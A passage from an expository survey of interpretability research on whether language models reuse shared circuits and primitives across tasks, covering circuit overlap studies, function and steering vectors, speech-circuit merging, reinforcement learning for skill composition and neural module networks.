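They tested the rule on logical puzzles, including composite puzzles that build on the answers to simpler ones. When the composite puzzles were only 1.1 times as common as the simpler ones, networks learned the simpler ones first, as one would expect if networks reuse those answers. Networks learned most of the composite puzzles first when these were five times as common, apparently by direct shortcuts. Whether a network shares parts may therefore depend on how often each task occurs in its training data, so limited capacity is a reason to look for reuse but doesn't guarantee it.

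### Choosing a name and choosing a colour

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for parts of GPT-2 Medium that two tasks share. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence with "Mary" because John is the person giving. In the other, it is given a list of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the colour of one of them.

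In the name task, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. *Inhibition heads* pass this information on, which keeps later *mover heads* from attending to "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. In the colour task, similar heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice. *Content gatherer heads* carry information about the pencil to the end of the prompt, and mover heads copy a colour.

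Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits with *path patching*, a form of activation patching that isolates the effect of one component on another. The two circuits contain 32 heads between them, and 25 (78 per cent) are in both. The name task also uses three inhibition heads and a *negative mover head*, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The colour task uses three content gatherer heads instead. Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap this much. The published circuit for a "greater than" task in GPT-2 Small has essentially no heads in common with the one for names.

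GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions correctly, although it always chose one of the three colours. Its three inhibition heads were active but attended to all the colours, including the right one. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent.

Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong. The negative mover head lowers the wrong colours' scores, and adjusting it alone raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent. Adjusting only the inhibition heads was more informative. Accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent, and the mover heads changed as expected from the name task, attending less to the wrong colours and contributing roughly three times as much to the output. This is good evidence, which a count of shared heads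 could not have provided, that inhibition and mover heads work together in the same way on names and on colours, provided that the inhibition heads attend to the right tokens.

*Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) compared circuits for ten operations on strings, such as copying a sequence, and found that operations with similar functions have overlapping circuits. Reuse is more likely here than among unrelated tasks, because the dataset's designers made all the operations related.

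Tasks can also share recurring patterns in how a network's activity changes over time, which a list of heads would not capture. In *Flexible Multitask Computation in Recurrent Networks Utilizes Shared Dynamical Motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on many tasks at once and found such patterns, which they call *dynamical motifs*. For example, several tasks that require remembering a direction use the same ring of stable states, with a point on the ring for each direction. In networks whose units could only have positive activations, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and removing a cluster harmed some tasks and not others.

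### Six tasks and five models

A component could belong to two circuits because every task needs it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, argue that studies of shared circuits had not ruled this out. They compared six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of school science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. They used five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

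For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every part affects the answer and kept the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual neurons. They then calculated four measures:

- *Reuse* is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If 21 of an example's 24 components do, its share is 87.5 per cent.
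- *Necessity* is the accuracy that a task loses when its circuit is removed, beyond the loss from removing a random set of the same size and composition, as a fraction of the original accuracy.
- The *specificity gap* is the accuracy that a task loses without its own circuit, minus its average loss without each of the other five tasks' circuits. If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 40 without the others, the gap is 20 points.
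- The *Jaccard overlap* of two circuits is the number of parts they share divided by the number in either. The 78 per cent for names and colours is a figure of this kind.

Reuse here means that a part recurs across examples of one task, while the specificity gap and the overlap compare different tasks. The table gives the median for reuse and averages for the rest. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with a second method of estimating effects. Both methods multiply the change in a part's activation between two versions of a prompt by an estimate of how sensitive the answer is to that part. *EAP-IG* estimates this sensitivity by averaging ordinary gradients over several points between the two versions, and *RelP* calculates it by different rules.

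| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse across examples | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, parts set to zero | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, parts set to their average | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

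The circuits of heads and MLP blocks that EAP-IG finds recur reliably and matter to the answer. But removing a task's own circuit lowers performance on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit, so these circuits barely distinguish how a model does addition from how it answers science questions. Circuits of neurons are specific to their task, but the neurons that recur are only a small fraction of those the model uses on any one example.

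Part of the first result comes from how the researchers chose the circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, and its addition circuits contain an average of 23.7 MLP blocks and 0.3 heads. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, whatever the tasks. This can't explain the whole result, because the gap was also close to zero in the two Llama models, whose circuits mostly contain more heads than MLP blocks.

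Li and Subramani then removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For most tasks, this harmed performance on the other tasks about as much as on the task itself. The exception was addition, where removing the components exclusive to its circuit reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks. At least one task therefore seems to have components of its own, even at this coarse level of analysis.

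### Why so few neurons recur

Low neuron reuse might only mean that the examples have little in common. Two science questions can require different facts, so a model may use different neurons to answer them. This explanation is less convincing for addition, where one would expect a shared procedure. Yet in Gemma 2 2B, only 4 per cent of an addition example's neurons belonged to the task's circuit.

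When Li and Subramani used sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons as the parts in this model, the figure for addition rose to 41 per cent. On most other tasks, features recurred little more often than neurons did. Features may be a better unit than neurons for addition, although this result comes from one task in one model. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and had roughly a tenth as many parts.

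Even when parts recur across examples, they may not be the ones that make the decision, as the name task shows. Removing the 256 features that recurred across its examples left Gemma's accuracy at 100 per cent. Removing the top tenth of each example's own features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence's template, and that the features that select the name differ between examples.

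### Two methods, two circuits

When EAP-IG and RelP are each used to find a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks for the same task and model, the two circuits have an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.23. The circuits EAP-IG finds for two different tasks have an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method changes the list of parts more than changing the task does.

RelP's neuron circuits are as necessary as those from EAP-IG, yet the two sets of neurons overlap by only 0.16. So the low overlap doesn't seem to be due to RelP finding worse circuits, although its circuits of heads and MLP blocks have a necessity of only 0.11. The methods may be selecting different members of a group of interchangeable parts, as repeated searches for one task did in the Pythia models. Whatever the reason, an overlap between two tasks means little unless the same method produced both circuits, and even then it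 may partly reflect the kind of component that the method tends to select.

### Does a primitive have to be specific?

A small specificity gap is not evidence against primitives, because if a model had one routine for comparing numbers, removing it should harm every task that involves a comparison. Li and Subramani accept that models may generalise because they reuse operations like this, and that the shared parts may themselves be worth studying.

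An analyst who only removes parts can't distinguish an operation that many tasks use from something the system needs to run at all. In Jonas and Kording's simulated chip, for instance, a transistor that every game needed could have belonged to an adder, which does part of the computation, or to a circuit that keeps the chip running.

In one of the Llama models, all six tasks share 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads). One of these heads attends 7.9 times as strongly to the marker at the beginning of the text as to the rest of the prompt, so it probably does nothing specific to any of the six tasks. The other two attend to relevant words in every task and could perform a shared operation. Li and Subramani did not analyse what the MLP blocks do. They also left out tasks that take several steps, such as finding a route, where shared operations might be easier to recognise.

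### The same heads reading different facts

In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested whether heads shared across tasks change their role with the task. Each prompt states whether A links to B, B to C, and A to C. In one task the model has to say whether the path from A through B to C is complete, and in another it has to say whether A links directly to C. The facts stay the same across tasks, so a change in a head's behaviour must come from the question.

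A head's *influence* is how far a later part of the network moves when the head's output is pushed a fixed distance along a chosen direction. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, a small open model, one head's influence on a later head was 0.0107 when the question was about the path and 0.0238 when it was about the direct link. Its influence on a later point in the residual stream fell from 0.0446 to 0.0346. The pattern of influence also changed between the two questions in four larger models, though only slightly in one.

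In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, Mohapatra and Bassett also changed the task without changing the prompt. The written question was about the first link, but they added a vector to early activations that made the model answer about the second. The answer switched on all 512 prompts where the two links called for different answers, while random vectors changed no answers. They then measured how strongly two later heads responded to each of the three facts. In Gemma, the second link's share of the total response rose by 79 percentage points in one head and 97 in the other. In Qwen, it rose by 69 and 92 points.

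Whether these heads do a different job after the edit depends on how the job is described. "Reads the first link" fits only before the edit, but "reads the link being asked about" fits both before and after. Similarly, a mover head copies "Mary" in one task and "blue" in the other. On the broader description, each head performs the same operation on different inputs, as a primitive should.

Mohapatra and Bassett's results on how the heads affect one another are harder to explain in this way. For each prompt, they calculated one matrix before the edit and one after it, each describing how a later head responds to changes in an earlier head's output. If the connection between the heads were the same in both tasks, the average of the two matrices should predict the later head's response about as well as the matrix for the current task. Using the current task's matrix instead of the average reduced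 the error by 53.6 per cent in Gemma, where the task clearly changes the connection, but by only 5.0 per cent in Qwen, where the task barely changes it.

These heads also contribute little to the decision. Restoring either one to its original output reversed less than 2 per cent of the edit's effect on the answer. The researchers also tested the matrices on the same prompts they came from, so an analyst might not be able to predict a head's effect on a new prompt.

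### What a claim of reuse has to measure

None of these studies measures all three of overlap, specificity and sameness of role for the same parts across a wide range of tasks. Showing that tasks share a primitive requires all three measurements, each with a suitable comparison.

An overlap of 78 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between repeated searches for one task and the overlap between unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani report an overlap of 56 per cent for pairs of different tasks, which suggests that the figure for unrelated tasks could also be high. However, they counted MLP blocks as well as heads, and used another method and other models.

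Showing that a part is specific to one operation requires testing it on tasks that should not need that operation but otherwise match those that do. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that two tasks with yes-or-no answers use some of the same attention heads. The shared heads might weigh evidence, or they might only help produce "yes" or "no". A third task with the same answers but no evidence to weigh could help distinguish these explanations.

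To show that a part does the same job in different tasks, an analyst needs to predict what it will do in another task. Suppose they think that one attention head picks the smaller of two numbers when a model compares distances and when it compares rents. They could record the head's activation when the first of two distances is smaller, then insert it while the model compares two flats, the second of which is cheaper. If the head does the same job in both tasks, the model should now favour the first flat. If the answer doesn't change, the head may still matter to both tasks, but the analyst has no evidence that it does the same job in each.

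## Whether primitives combine to produce decisions

Even if lookup, addition and comparison each did the same job in many tasks, listing them would not explain why a model chose the sequence 0–5–4–1–3–2–0. The explanation also needs a rule for combining them. That rule should cover combinations that researchers did not use to identify the primitives, and its predictions will depend on the kind of combination.

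In a *sequence*, each operation changes a state that the next one starts from, as when a model extends a route one city at a time. If a system performs every operation reliably, it should be able to handle them in new orders and longer chains, with more errors as the chain grows.

In *nesting*, one operation takes the results of others as its inputs. To compare the lengths of two routes, a model needs both total distances, and it has to keep one while it works out the other. Any operation that produces the right kind of result should be able to supply these inputs, so a model that can compare two total distances should also be able to compare two total rents.

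*Vector addition* operates on a model's activations. If adding one vector makes the model do task A and adding another makes it do task B, adding both should make it do the two together, even if it has never seen them combined. But the order of the tasks can matter. Starting from 3, doubling and then adding one gives 7, while adding one and then doubling gives 8. The sum of a "double" vector and an "add one" vector is the same in both cases, so something else in the network has to determine which operation comes first.

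### Vectors that trigger a task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models ten pairs of words that followed a pattern, such as words and their opposites, and then a new word to complete. They recorded each attention head's average output on these prompts. They then shuffled the answers so that the pairs showed no pattern, replaced one head's output with its earlier average, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they added up the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effects and called the sum the task's *function vector*.

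Adding these function vectors while GPT-J processed prompts without examples raised its average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. The test included only words for which GPT-J answered correctly when given examples. The vectors work best when added in early and middle layers and have little effect in late ones. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out. The vector is therefore more like a line of code that calls a routine stored elsewhere than like the routine itself.

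They also tested whether the vectors add up. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model can copy the first country, copy the last one, or name the capital of the first. Naming the capital of the last country should then follow by arithmetic:

last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on four tasks of this kind, each applied to the last word in a list.

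| Task | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector extracted from examples | Vector from arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Give the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The calculated vector works better than showing the model ten examples for capitals, but it hardly works for French. Todd and colleagues suggest that addition succeeds because choosing a word and transforming it are separate components of the task. That is plausible, but translation is also a transformation, so their explanation does not predict which sums will fail.

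### How AlgoTrace finds its primitives

Lippl and colleagues adapted this method to long reasoning. They had Phi-4 process written solutions to the route problem and recorded its layer 17 activations at every token. They sorted the activations into 50 groups with *k-means clustering*, which assigns each activation to the nearest of 50 centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

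The researchers labeled each cluster by looking at its tokens and the surrounding text. GPT-4o also labeled the clusters, using 50 sample tokens from each with 15 tokens of context on either side, and its labels mostly agreed with theirs. The clusters they turned into route-planning vectors come from five solutions written by Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 with further training in reasoning. But the activations came from Phi-4 itself, so the clusters describe how Phi-4 represents another model's reasoning.

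A solution to the six-city problem could pass through these clusters as follows.

| Cluster | Where it is active | In the six-city problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Where the text picks out the closest city | City 5 is closest to City 0, at 37 |
| Compute distance | Just before a route's total | 37 + 26 + 28 + 27 + 32 + 45 = 195 |
| Compare or verify | On a total that a check will follow | 195 |
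| Generate new path | Just before another candidate route | 0–5–3–2–1–4–0, with a total of 206 |
| Compare or verify 2 | In the comparison itself | 206 is worse than 195 |
| Final answer | Where the text presents the answer | 0–5–4–1–3–2–0, 195 |

Lippl and colleagues then counted how often each cluster follows every other cluster. Clusters form larger groups, such as those for writing out a route or adding up distances, and most transitions stay within a group. The steps therefore come in a regular order, but this doesn't show that one step uses the result of the step before, because any text with a fixed format would also produce regular transitions.

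The share of tokens in each cluster does distinguish different procedures. To compare two solutions with shares *f* and *g*, the researchers calculate

χ(*f*, *g*) = Σ (*f*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ)² / (*f*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ)

which is 0 if the shares are identical and 2 if the solutions have no clusters in common. By this measure, Phi-4's solutions fall into two types, a brute-force search and a guess that it doesn't try to improve. Phi-4-Reasoning's solutions resemble one another. It tends to start with the nearest-neighbour route from City 0 and then edit it. The clusters therefore pass the test that NAND gates failed, since different procedures come apart differently.

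### Injecting the vectors

For each cluster, Lippl and colleagues averaged the output of 35 attention heads over the cluster's tokens. They chose the heads for their effect on six simple word tasks, including antonyms and capitals, and not for anything to do with routes. They then added the resulting vector *v* to the residual stream *h* while Phi-4 was writing a solution:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength. They gave the model some random routes to start from, tried several strengths in each of six layers, and reported each vector's largest effect on each of six behaviours. For each vector, the table shows how much the behaviour it should promote changed from the model's normal output. It also shows the effect at one fixed layer and strength, and the effect of a substitute vector that matches only the 100 tokens the original promotes most.

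| Vector | Behaviour | Largest effect | Layer 17, strength 1.25 | Substitute vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Share of nearest-neighbour routes | +56.1% | +0.7% | +21.1% |
| Generate new path | Number of different valid routes | +143.9% | +58.4% | +62.0% |
| Compute distance | Tokens before the first distance sum | −86.5% | −85.9% | −71.9% |
| Final answer | Tokens before the final answer | −81.5% | −60.5% | −16.2% |
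| Compare or verify | Comparison words | +1,103.7% | +30.5% | +2,458.5% |
| Compare or verify 2 | Verification words | +706.5% | −26.1% | +71.7% |

The vectors for generating a path, computing a distance and giving the final answer still work well at the fixed setting. The nearest-neighbour vector has almost no effect there, which Lippl and colleagues attribute to it working better in earlier layers. They describe it as the only exception, but by their own figures the second verification vector reduces verification words at that setting.

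The substitute vectors test a simpler explanation, that a vector merely makes certain words more likely. In most cases the original works better than its substitute, so it carries more than a list of words. The exception is the vector for comparisons, whose substitute has more than twice the effect. As another control, the researchers injected the vectors at the end of the network, where they can only change which words come out, and subtracted that effect. For nearest-neighbour routes, this reduced the effect from 56.1 to 33.2 per cent.

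The effects are also less specific than the table suggests. The nearest-neighbour vector's largest effect on nearest-neighbour routes is 56 per cent, but it raises verification words by up to 104 per cent. These maxima come from different settings, and at the setting that gives 56 per cent, verification words rise by 40 per cent. Some of this rise could occur because checking a route naturally follows proposing one.

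That explanation doesn't cover what happens at the other vectors' best settings. When the distance vector has its largest effect, Phi-4 writes no valid routes at all. With either verification vector, the number of valid routes falls by more than 95 per cent. In these cases the induced step displaces the rest of the procedure. A primitive should instead fit into the procedure, so that the model computes the distance of a route it has just written and then continues. None of the six measures records whether the model chooses a shorter route, so the experiment provides little evidence about the decision itself.

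### Vectors from other tasks

Vectors for picking one item from a path had more selective effects. Lippl and colleagues extracted one vector from examples that asked for a path's first node and another from examples that asked for its last. After Phi-4 had written a candidate route while working on a route problem, they injected one of the vectors and looked at the next 20 tokens. The first-node vector made the model mention the route's first city significantly more often (*p* < 10⁻⁶), while the last-node vector did not (*p* = 0.74). For the last city, only the last-node vector significantly increased mentions. Each vector therefore has its own effect inside a longer procedure that it was not extracted from.

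The vectors taken from competition mathematics are less selective. Four of them, for solving equations, verification, spatial reasoning and planning the final answer, each increased both the number of routes and the share of nearest-neighbour routes when injected into route planning. A vector for solving equations should not make a model visit the nearest city, so these vectors may simply push Phi-4 towards a more thorough style of reasoning.

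To test vector addition, Lippl and colleagues combined two graph tasks. In one, the model must find the last node of a path, and in the other, it must pick which of two nodes has the higher reward. In the combined task, it must compare the last nodes of two paths and name the one with the higher reward. In their example, the paths are B–O–Q–D–A and C–W–V. A has a reward of 65 and V has a reward of 15, so the correct answer is A. The prompt also lists rewards of 75 and 45 for a node Y, which is on neither path.

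Adding both vectors to Llama-3-8B, without any examples in the prompt, brought it close to its performance with examples. Either vector alone also helped. Order matters in this task, because a model that looked for the highest reward before checking the paths would pick Y. The sum of the vectors can't specify the order, so Llama must have supplied it some other way. The same addition failed in some of the other models, which included both versions of Phi-4 and three Qwen models. Lippl and colleagues suggest that models may implement composition differently.

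### If it can be induced, is it a primitive?

Lippl and colleagues propose defining primitives causally, at a level of detail that an intervention can induce. A vector can make a model choose nearest neighbours in general, but they think it unlikely that one could make it choose only the nearest neighbour of the second city. Of these two steps, only the general one would then count as a primitive.

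An advantage of this criterion is that an experiment can prove a proposed primitive wrong, but it does not rule out parts that are too large. Function vectors can induce translation into French, and other researchers have induced whole personality traits, which are clearly not minimal operations. The criterion could require the *smallest* behaviour that an intervention can induce, but that would depend on the technique. For example, an analyst who injected the nearest-neighbour vector only while the model was leaving the second city might well induce the narrower step after all.

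Inducing a behaviour also doesn't show how it normally comes about. Adding a vector could trigger distance calculations by a route that the model never uses on its own. Lippl and colleagues have some evidence against this. Their vectors are averages of activations that occurred while the model was processing the steps in question, and *subtracting* the distance vector made Phi-4 less likely to calculate a distance. But subtraction can also push activations outside their usual range. A better test of whether the model uses the vector would remove only the part of each activation that lies along the vector, and check whether this impairs distance calculations more than other steps.

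The analyst also chooses the number of clusters, and k-means will return 50 whether or not the activations form natural groups. Lippl and colleagues tried other numbers and found that the similarities between solutions hardly changed between 50 and 100 clusters, with a correlation above 0.98. A nearest-neighbour cluster also appeared with 100. So the overall findings don't depend on using 50 clusters, but the list of proposed primitives might. Eight of the 46 clusters that GPT-4o labelled reflected punctuation and other features of the text, not steps in an algorithm. The researchers also acknowledge that the clusters don't always correspond to a known algorithm.

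### Short lists with endless combinations

*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) gives a general account of what primitives are for. It starts with a finite set of primitives *P* and a set of operators *C*, such as sequencing, branching and repetition. The *closure* of *P* under *C* is everything one can build by repeatedly applying the operators. For example, starting from 0 and repeatedly adding 1 produces all the natural numbers. A finite set of primitives has an infinite closure if at least one operator can be repeated without limit and the results still fit together.

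The paper acknowledges that an infinite closure is easy to get, and sets the harder problem of finding the smallest *P* and *C* whose closure covers the relevant tasks. But a single NAND gate, with wiring as the operator, already covers every finite computation. To exclude it, the measure of size must also count the length of each solution, which would be enormous for a route built from gates. The proposed minimum description length measure could do this if it counts the solutions as well as the list.

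The framework does not independently support AlgoTrace, because Momennejad is an author of both papers and the framework cites AlgoTrace as evidence that models contain such primitives.

### Merging 39 speech circuits

*CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) combines circuits instead of vectors. It extracts 39 circuits from HuBERT, a speech model, with one for each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants. Each circuit detects whether a recorded syllable contains one particular sound, such as the vowel "ee".

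Merging two circuits by keeping all the weights from both gave poor results. Some circuits keep 2 or 3 per cent of the weights in a matrix and others 15 to 20 per cent, so the denser circuit dominates. A weight that one circuit depends on can also interfere with another. Wei and colleagues therefore rescaled the circuits and merged them one matrix at a time, keeping a merger only if every circuit still performed its own task almost as well. They merged circuits into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on. If a matrix couldn't be shared at a later stage, the circuits already sharing it continued to do so.

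The merged system transcribed syllables of one vowel and one consonant with 64.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.0 per cent for the same circuits kept separate. At least some of the circuits shared 99.5 per cent of the matrices, and all of them shared 30.3 per cent.

None of the 39 circuits can transcribe a syllable by itself, so in a sense combining them produces a new ability. But the circuits transcribe syllables slightly better when they are used together without being merged. The ability comes from another circuit, which Wei and colleagues extracted to decide whether the vowel or the consonant comes first, and from a fixed template that puts the two sounds in that order. The experiment shows that many circuits can share weights without much interference, but not how HuBERT itself would combine them, because the researchers supplied the rule.

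### Training the parts or training the whole

If a model already builds its decisions from reusable parts, improving the parts should improve the decisions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. The tasks use data structures such as lists and search trees. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

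In one experiment, one copy of a small Qwen model was trained on single operations and another on combined tasks, for the same number of steps. Training on combined tasks improved performance on both. Training on single operations made the model better at those but often barely helped with combinations. On tasks that mixed insertions and deletions, it helped little or not at all, and accuracy stayed close to the untrained copy's as the number of switches between the two operations grew.

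The gap was widest for nesting. In one task, the model had to work through separate branches and then merge their results. Every version of the model was nearly perfect on the single operations, but the version trained only on those soon fell to almost zero on larger combined problems. A lack of skill at the single operations can't explain that drop.

Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. He and colleagues prove that

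probability of failure ≤ *C* × ε

where ε is the error rate on single operations in training. *C* depends on how much more common the situations in a combined task are than in training, added up over all its steps. For a chain of 20 steps, *C* is at least 20, so an error rate of 1 per cent guarantees only that the model fails at most 20 per cent of the time. If some situation is ten times as common in the chain as in training, *C* is at least 200 and the guarantee is worthless. When branches merge, the model also has to choose among several operations that are ready at once. Training on single operations never presents that choice, so even a perfect score on them guarantees nothing.

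*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar limit. Its problems are chains of calculations, each using the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations helped a model whose earlier training included chains of two, but it did not help a model that had learned only the separate calculations. The paper notes that this conflicts with a 2025 finding by Yuan and colleagues that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills they already have. Some earlier exposure to combinations may be necessary in only one of the two settings, and it isn't clear why.

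*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) gives more encouraging evidence about nesting. It used the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. From 2, 3, 4 and 5, one can make 21 as (3 + 4) × (5 − 2), or 25 as 5 × (4 + (3 − 2)). The first expression is balanced, while the second leans to the right, because each operation needs the result of everything to its right. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers and with shapes they had not met in training, which suggests that they reused smaller calculations. They learned the balanced shapes first and remained unreliable on those that lean to the right, possibly because a model writing from left to right has to commit to the outer step before it has worked out the inner one.

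These experiments don't examine the models' internals, and the researchers decided what counted as a skill. But the results suggest that a model has to learn to combine operations in addition to learning the operations themselves. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) suggests the same for models that learn from examples in a prompt, where success depends on recognising that a task is composite and matching each skill to the right step. A list of primitives for a decision therefore has to include whatever matches skills to steps and keeps track of intermediate results.

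### Predicting a new combination

The most informative test would be to identify primitives on separate tasks, then use them to predict what happens on a combined task before examining the model on it. Momennejad and Raileanu propose a similar test, in which removing a primitive should cause the failures expected from its role, and moving it to another context should transfer its function.

The two graph tasks can illustrate such predictions. Suppose an analyst has used one task to find a part of the model that identifies the end of a path, and the other to find a part that compares rewards. In the combined example, a model with both parts should answer A. Without the part that identifies path ends, it should go by reward alone and answer Y, which has the highest. Without the part that compares rewards, it should choose A or V about equally often. Removing a similarly sized part used for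 an unrelated task should not change the answer. If the model answered Q after losing either part, the analyst would have damaged the model without understanding what that part did.

A network's success on a combined task wouldn't be enough to show that it combines primitives, because it can learn a shortcut for that task instead, as some networks did with the composite puzzles that Minniti and colleagues used. Such a network would still have the primitives and use them on their own tasks, but removing them wouldn't change its answer on the combined task.

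The analyst should also be able to predict when a model will fail. Adding the two graph vectors worked in Llama-3-8B but not in some other models, and Lippl and colleagues found out which by testing each one. If they understood how Llama restricts the comparison to nodes at the end of a path, they could look for the same mechanism in another model and predict whether adding the vectors would work there.

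## Whether the parts match cognitive steps that people or models can name

Without its part for comparing rewards, a model should choose A or V about equally often. This prediction assumes that the part's name correctly describes what it does. If the part does something else, such as finding the numbers in the prompt, the prediction could fail even though the part exists and affects the answer.

A *computational* description explains what a part calculates from its inputs, while a *cognitive* description explains the role of that calculation in reasoning, such as comparing, verifying or recalling. Suppose a part subtracts one flat's rent from another's. It compares the flats if later parts use only the sign of the result to pick the cheaper one, but it works out a saving if they use the amount. An analyst who studies only the part that subtracts can't tell which description fits.

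A part's name may come from the engineer who designed it, from someone who reads the model's reasoning, or from the model itself. Engineers seem to have the easiest task, because they choose the name before training and can build the part to fit it.

### Modules that engineers named in advance

A *neural module network* answers a question by running a short program whose steps are small trained networks. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is `equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`. The *find* module should pick out every dog in the picture, and *filter* should keep only the black ones. The program then counts both sets and checks whether the numbers match. If there are two dogs and one is black, the counts are 2 and 1, so the sentence is false.

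Such a network is designed with named parts that seem to be cognitive primitives and a rule for combining them, and it uses the same *find* module for many questions. But training often rewards only the final answer, so the *find* module doesn't have to learn to find things.

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked what the modules did. In their visual task, the network judges whether a sentence correctly describes two images. A separate detector proposes boxes around objects, and each module gives every box a probability. Experts marked the correct boxes for 536 examples. A module's score, called F1, is high if it selects most of the right boxes and few wrong ones. The best possible score was 0.89, because the proposed boxes don't always match the objects. The researchers supplied the correct program for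 each sentence, so a badly chosen program can't explain a low score.

The basic network judged 71.2 per cent of the sentences correctly, almost as many as a network without modules (71.7 per cent). But its modules scored only 0.11. In one example, *find* missed one of two dogs because it was doing part of what *filter* should do, but the network still gave the right answer. In another, *find* gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet *count* produced the correct number.

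This was possible because *count* also had access to the visual features of the boxes, so it could do the other modules' work itself. Subramanian and colleagues tried several ways to prevent this.

| Version of the network | Correct answers | Module score |
|---|---|---|
| *Count* can see the visual features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| *Count* only adds up the probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| *Count* ignores overlapping and unlikely boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
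| As above, with irrelevant words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| As above, with *find* and *filter* trained beforehand instead | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| As above, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

Hiding words helps because a language model's vector for one word also carries information about neighbouring words. In "red car", the vector for "car" may already include "red", which would make *filter* redundant. One network that had to find llamas selected none, presumably because the sentence also contained "eating" and no llama in the picture was eating.

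The best version is 2.5 percentage points less accurate, but its module score is more than four times as high, about half of what was possible. The score also varies by object. The *find* module scored 0.71 for dogs but only 0.05 for safety pins, which are much rarer in the data, so its name is a fairly accurate description of what it does for some inputs and almost useless for others.

Whether a name fits can also depend on which other parts exist. In a second task, a network answered questions about written passages, such as which touchdown in a football game was the longest. *Find* should select all the touchdowns, and another module should pick the longest. Without that other module, *find* has to pick the longest itself. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the modules for sorting and comparing, the average error in the modules' outputs rose from 6.5 to 8.4. They also tested a module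 that can answer directly, without any of the named steps. In networks that had to write their own programs without examples, including this module raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5, but also raised the error in the other modules from 6.9 to 9.5.

If the named parts were real primitives, networks whose modules match their names should perform better on new combinations. The evidence is mixed. In the visual task, the researchers trained networks on short programs and tested them on longer ones, and also held back certain combinations of modules for testing. The networks with better module scores did no better, and the one with the worst score tended to do best. In the reading task, they trained on questions about maximum values and "greater than" and tested on minimum values and "less than". Extra training on the modules' outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3, though the gain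 could come partly from the extra information in training rather than from the modules matching their names.

These scores measure only whether a module's output matches its name. A *find* module with a perfect score would still contribute nothing to the answer if *count* didn't use its output, so an analyst also has to change that output and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

### Labels for written reasoning

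An ordinary language model has no named modules, but it often writes out its reasoning, and researchers can label the steps. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 elements drawn from research on human thinking.

| Group | Number of elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning invariants | 4 | Logical coherence, compositionality |
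| Meta-cognitive controls | 5 | Self-awareness, goal management |
| Reasoning representations | 7 | Sequential, causal and spatial organisation |
| Reasoning operations | 12 | Verification, backtracking, abstraction |

Only the twelve operations could be primitives in the sense of parts that make up larger operations. Logical coherence, for example, can't be one because it is the absence of contradictions across a whole piece of reasoning, so nobody could remove it separately to see what happens.

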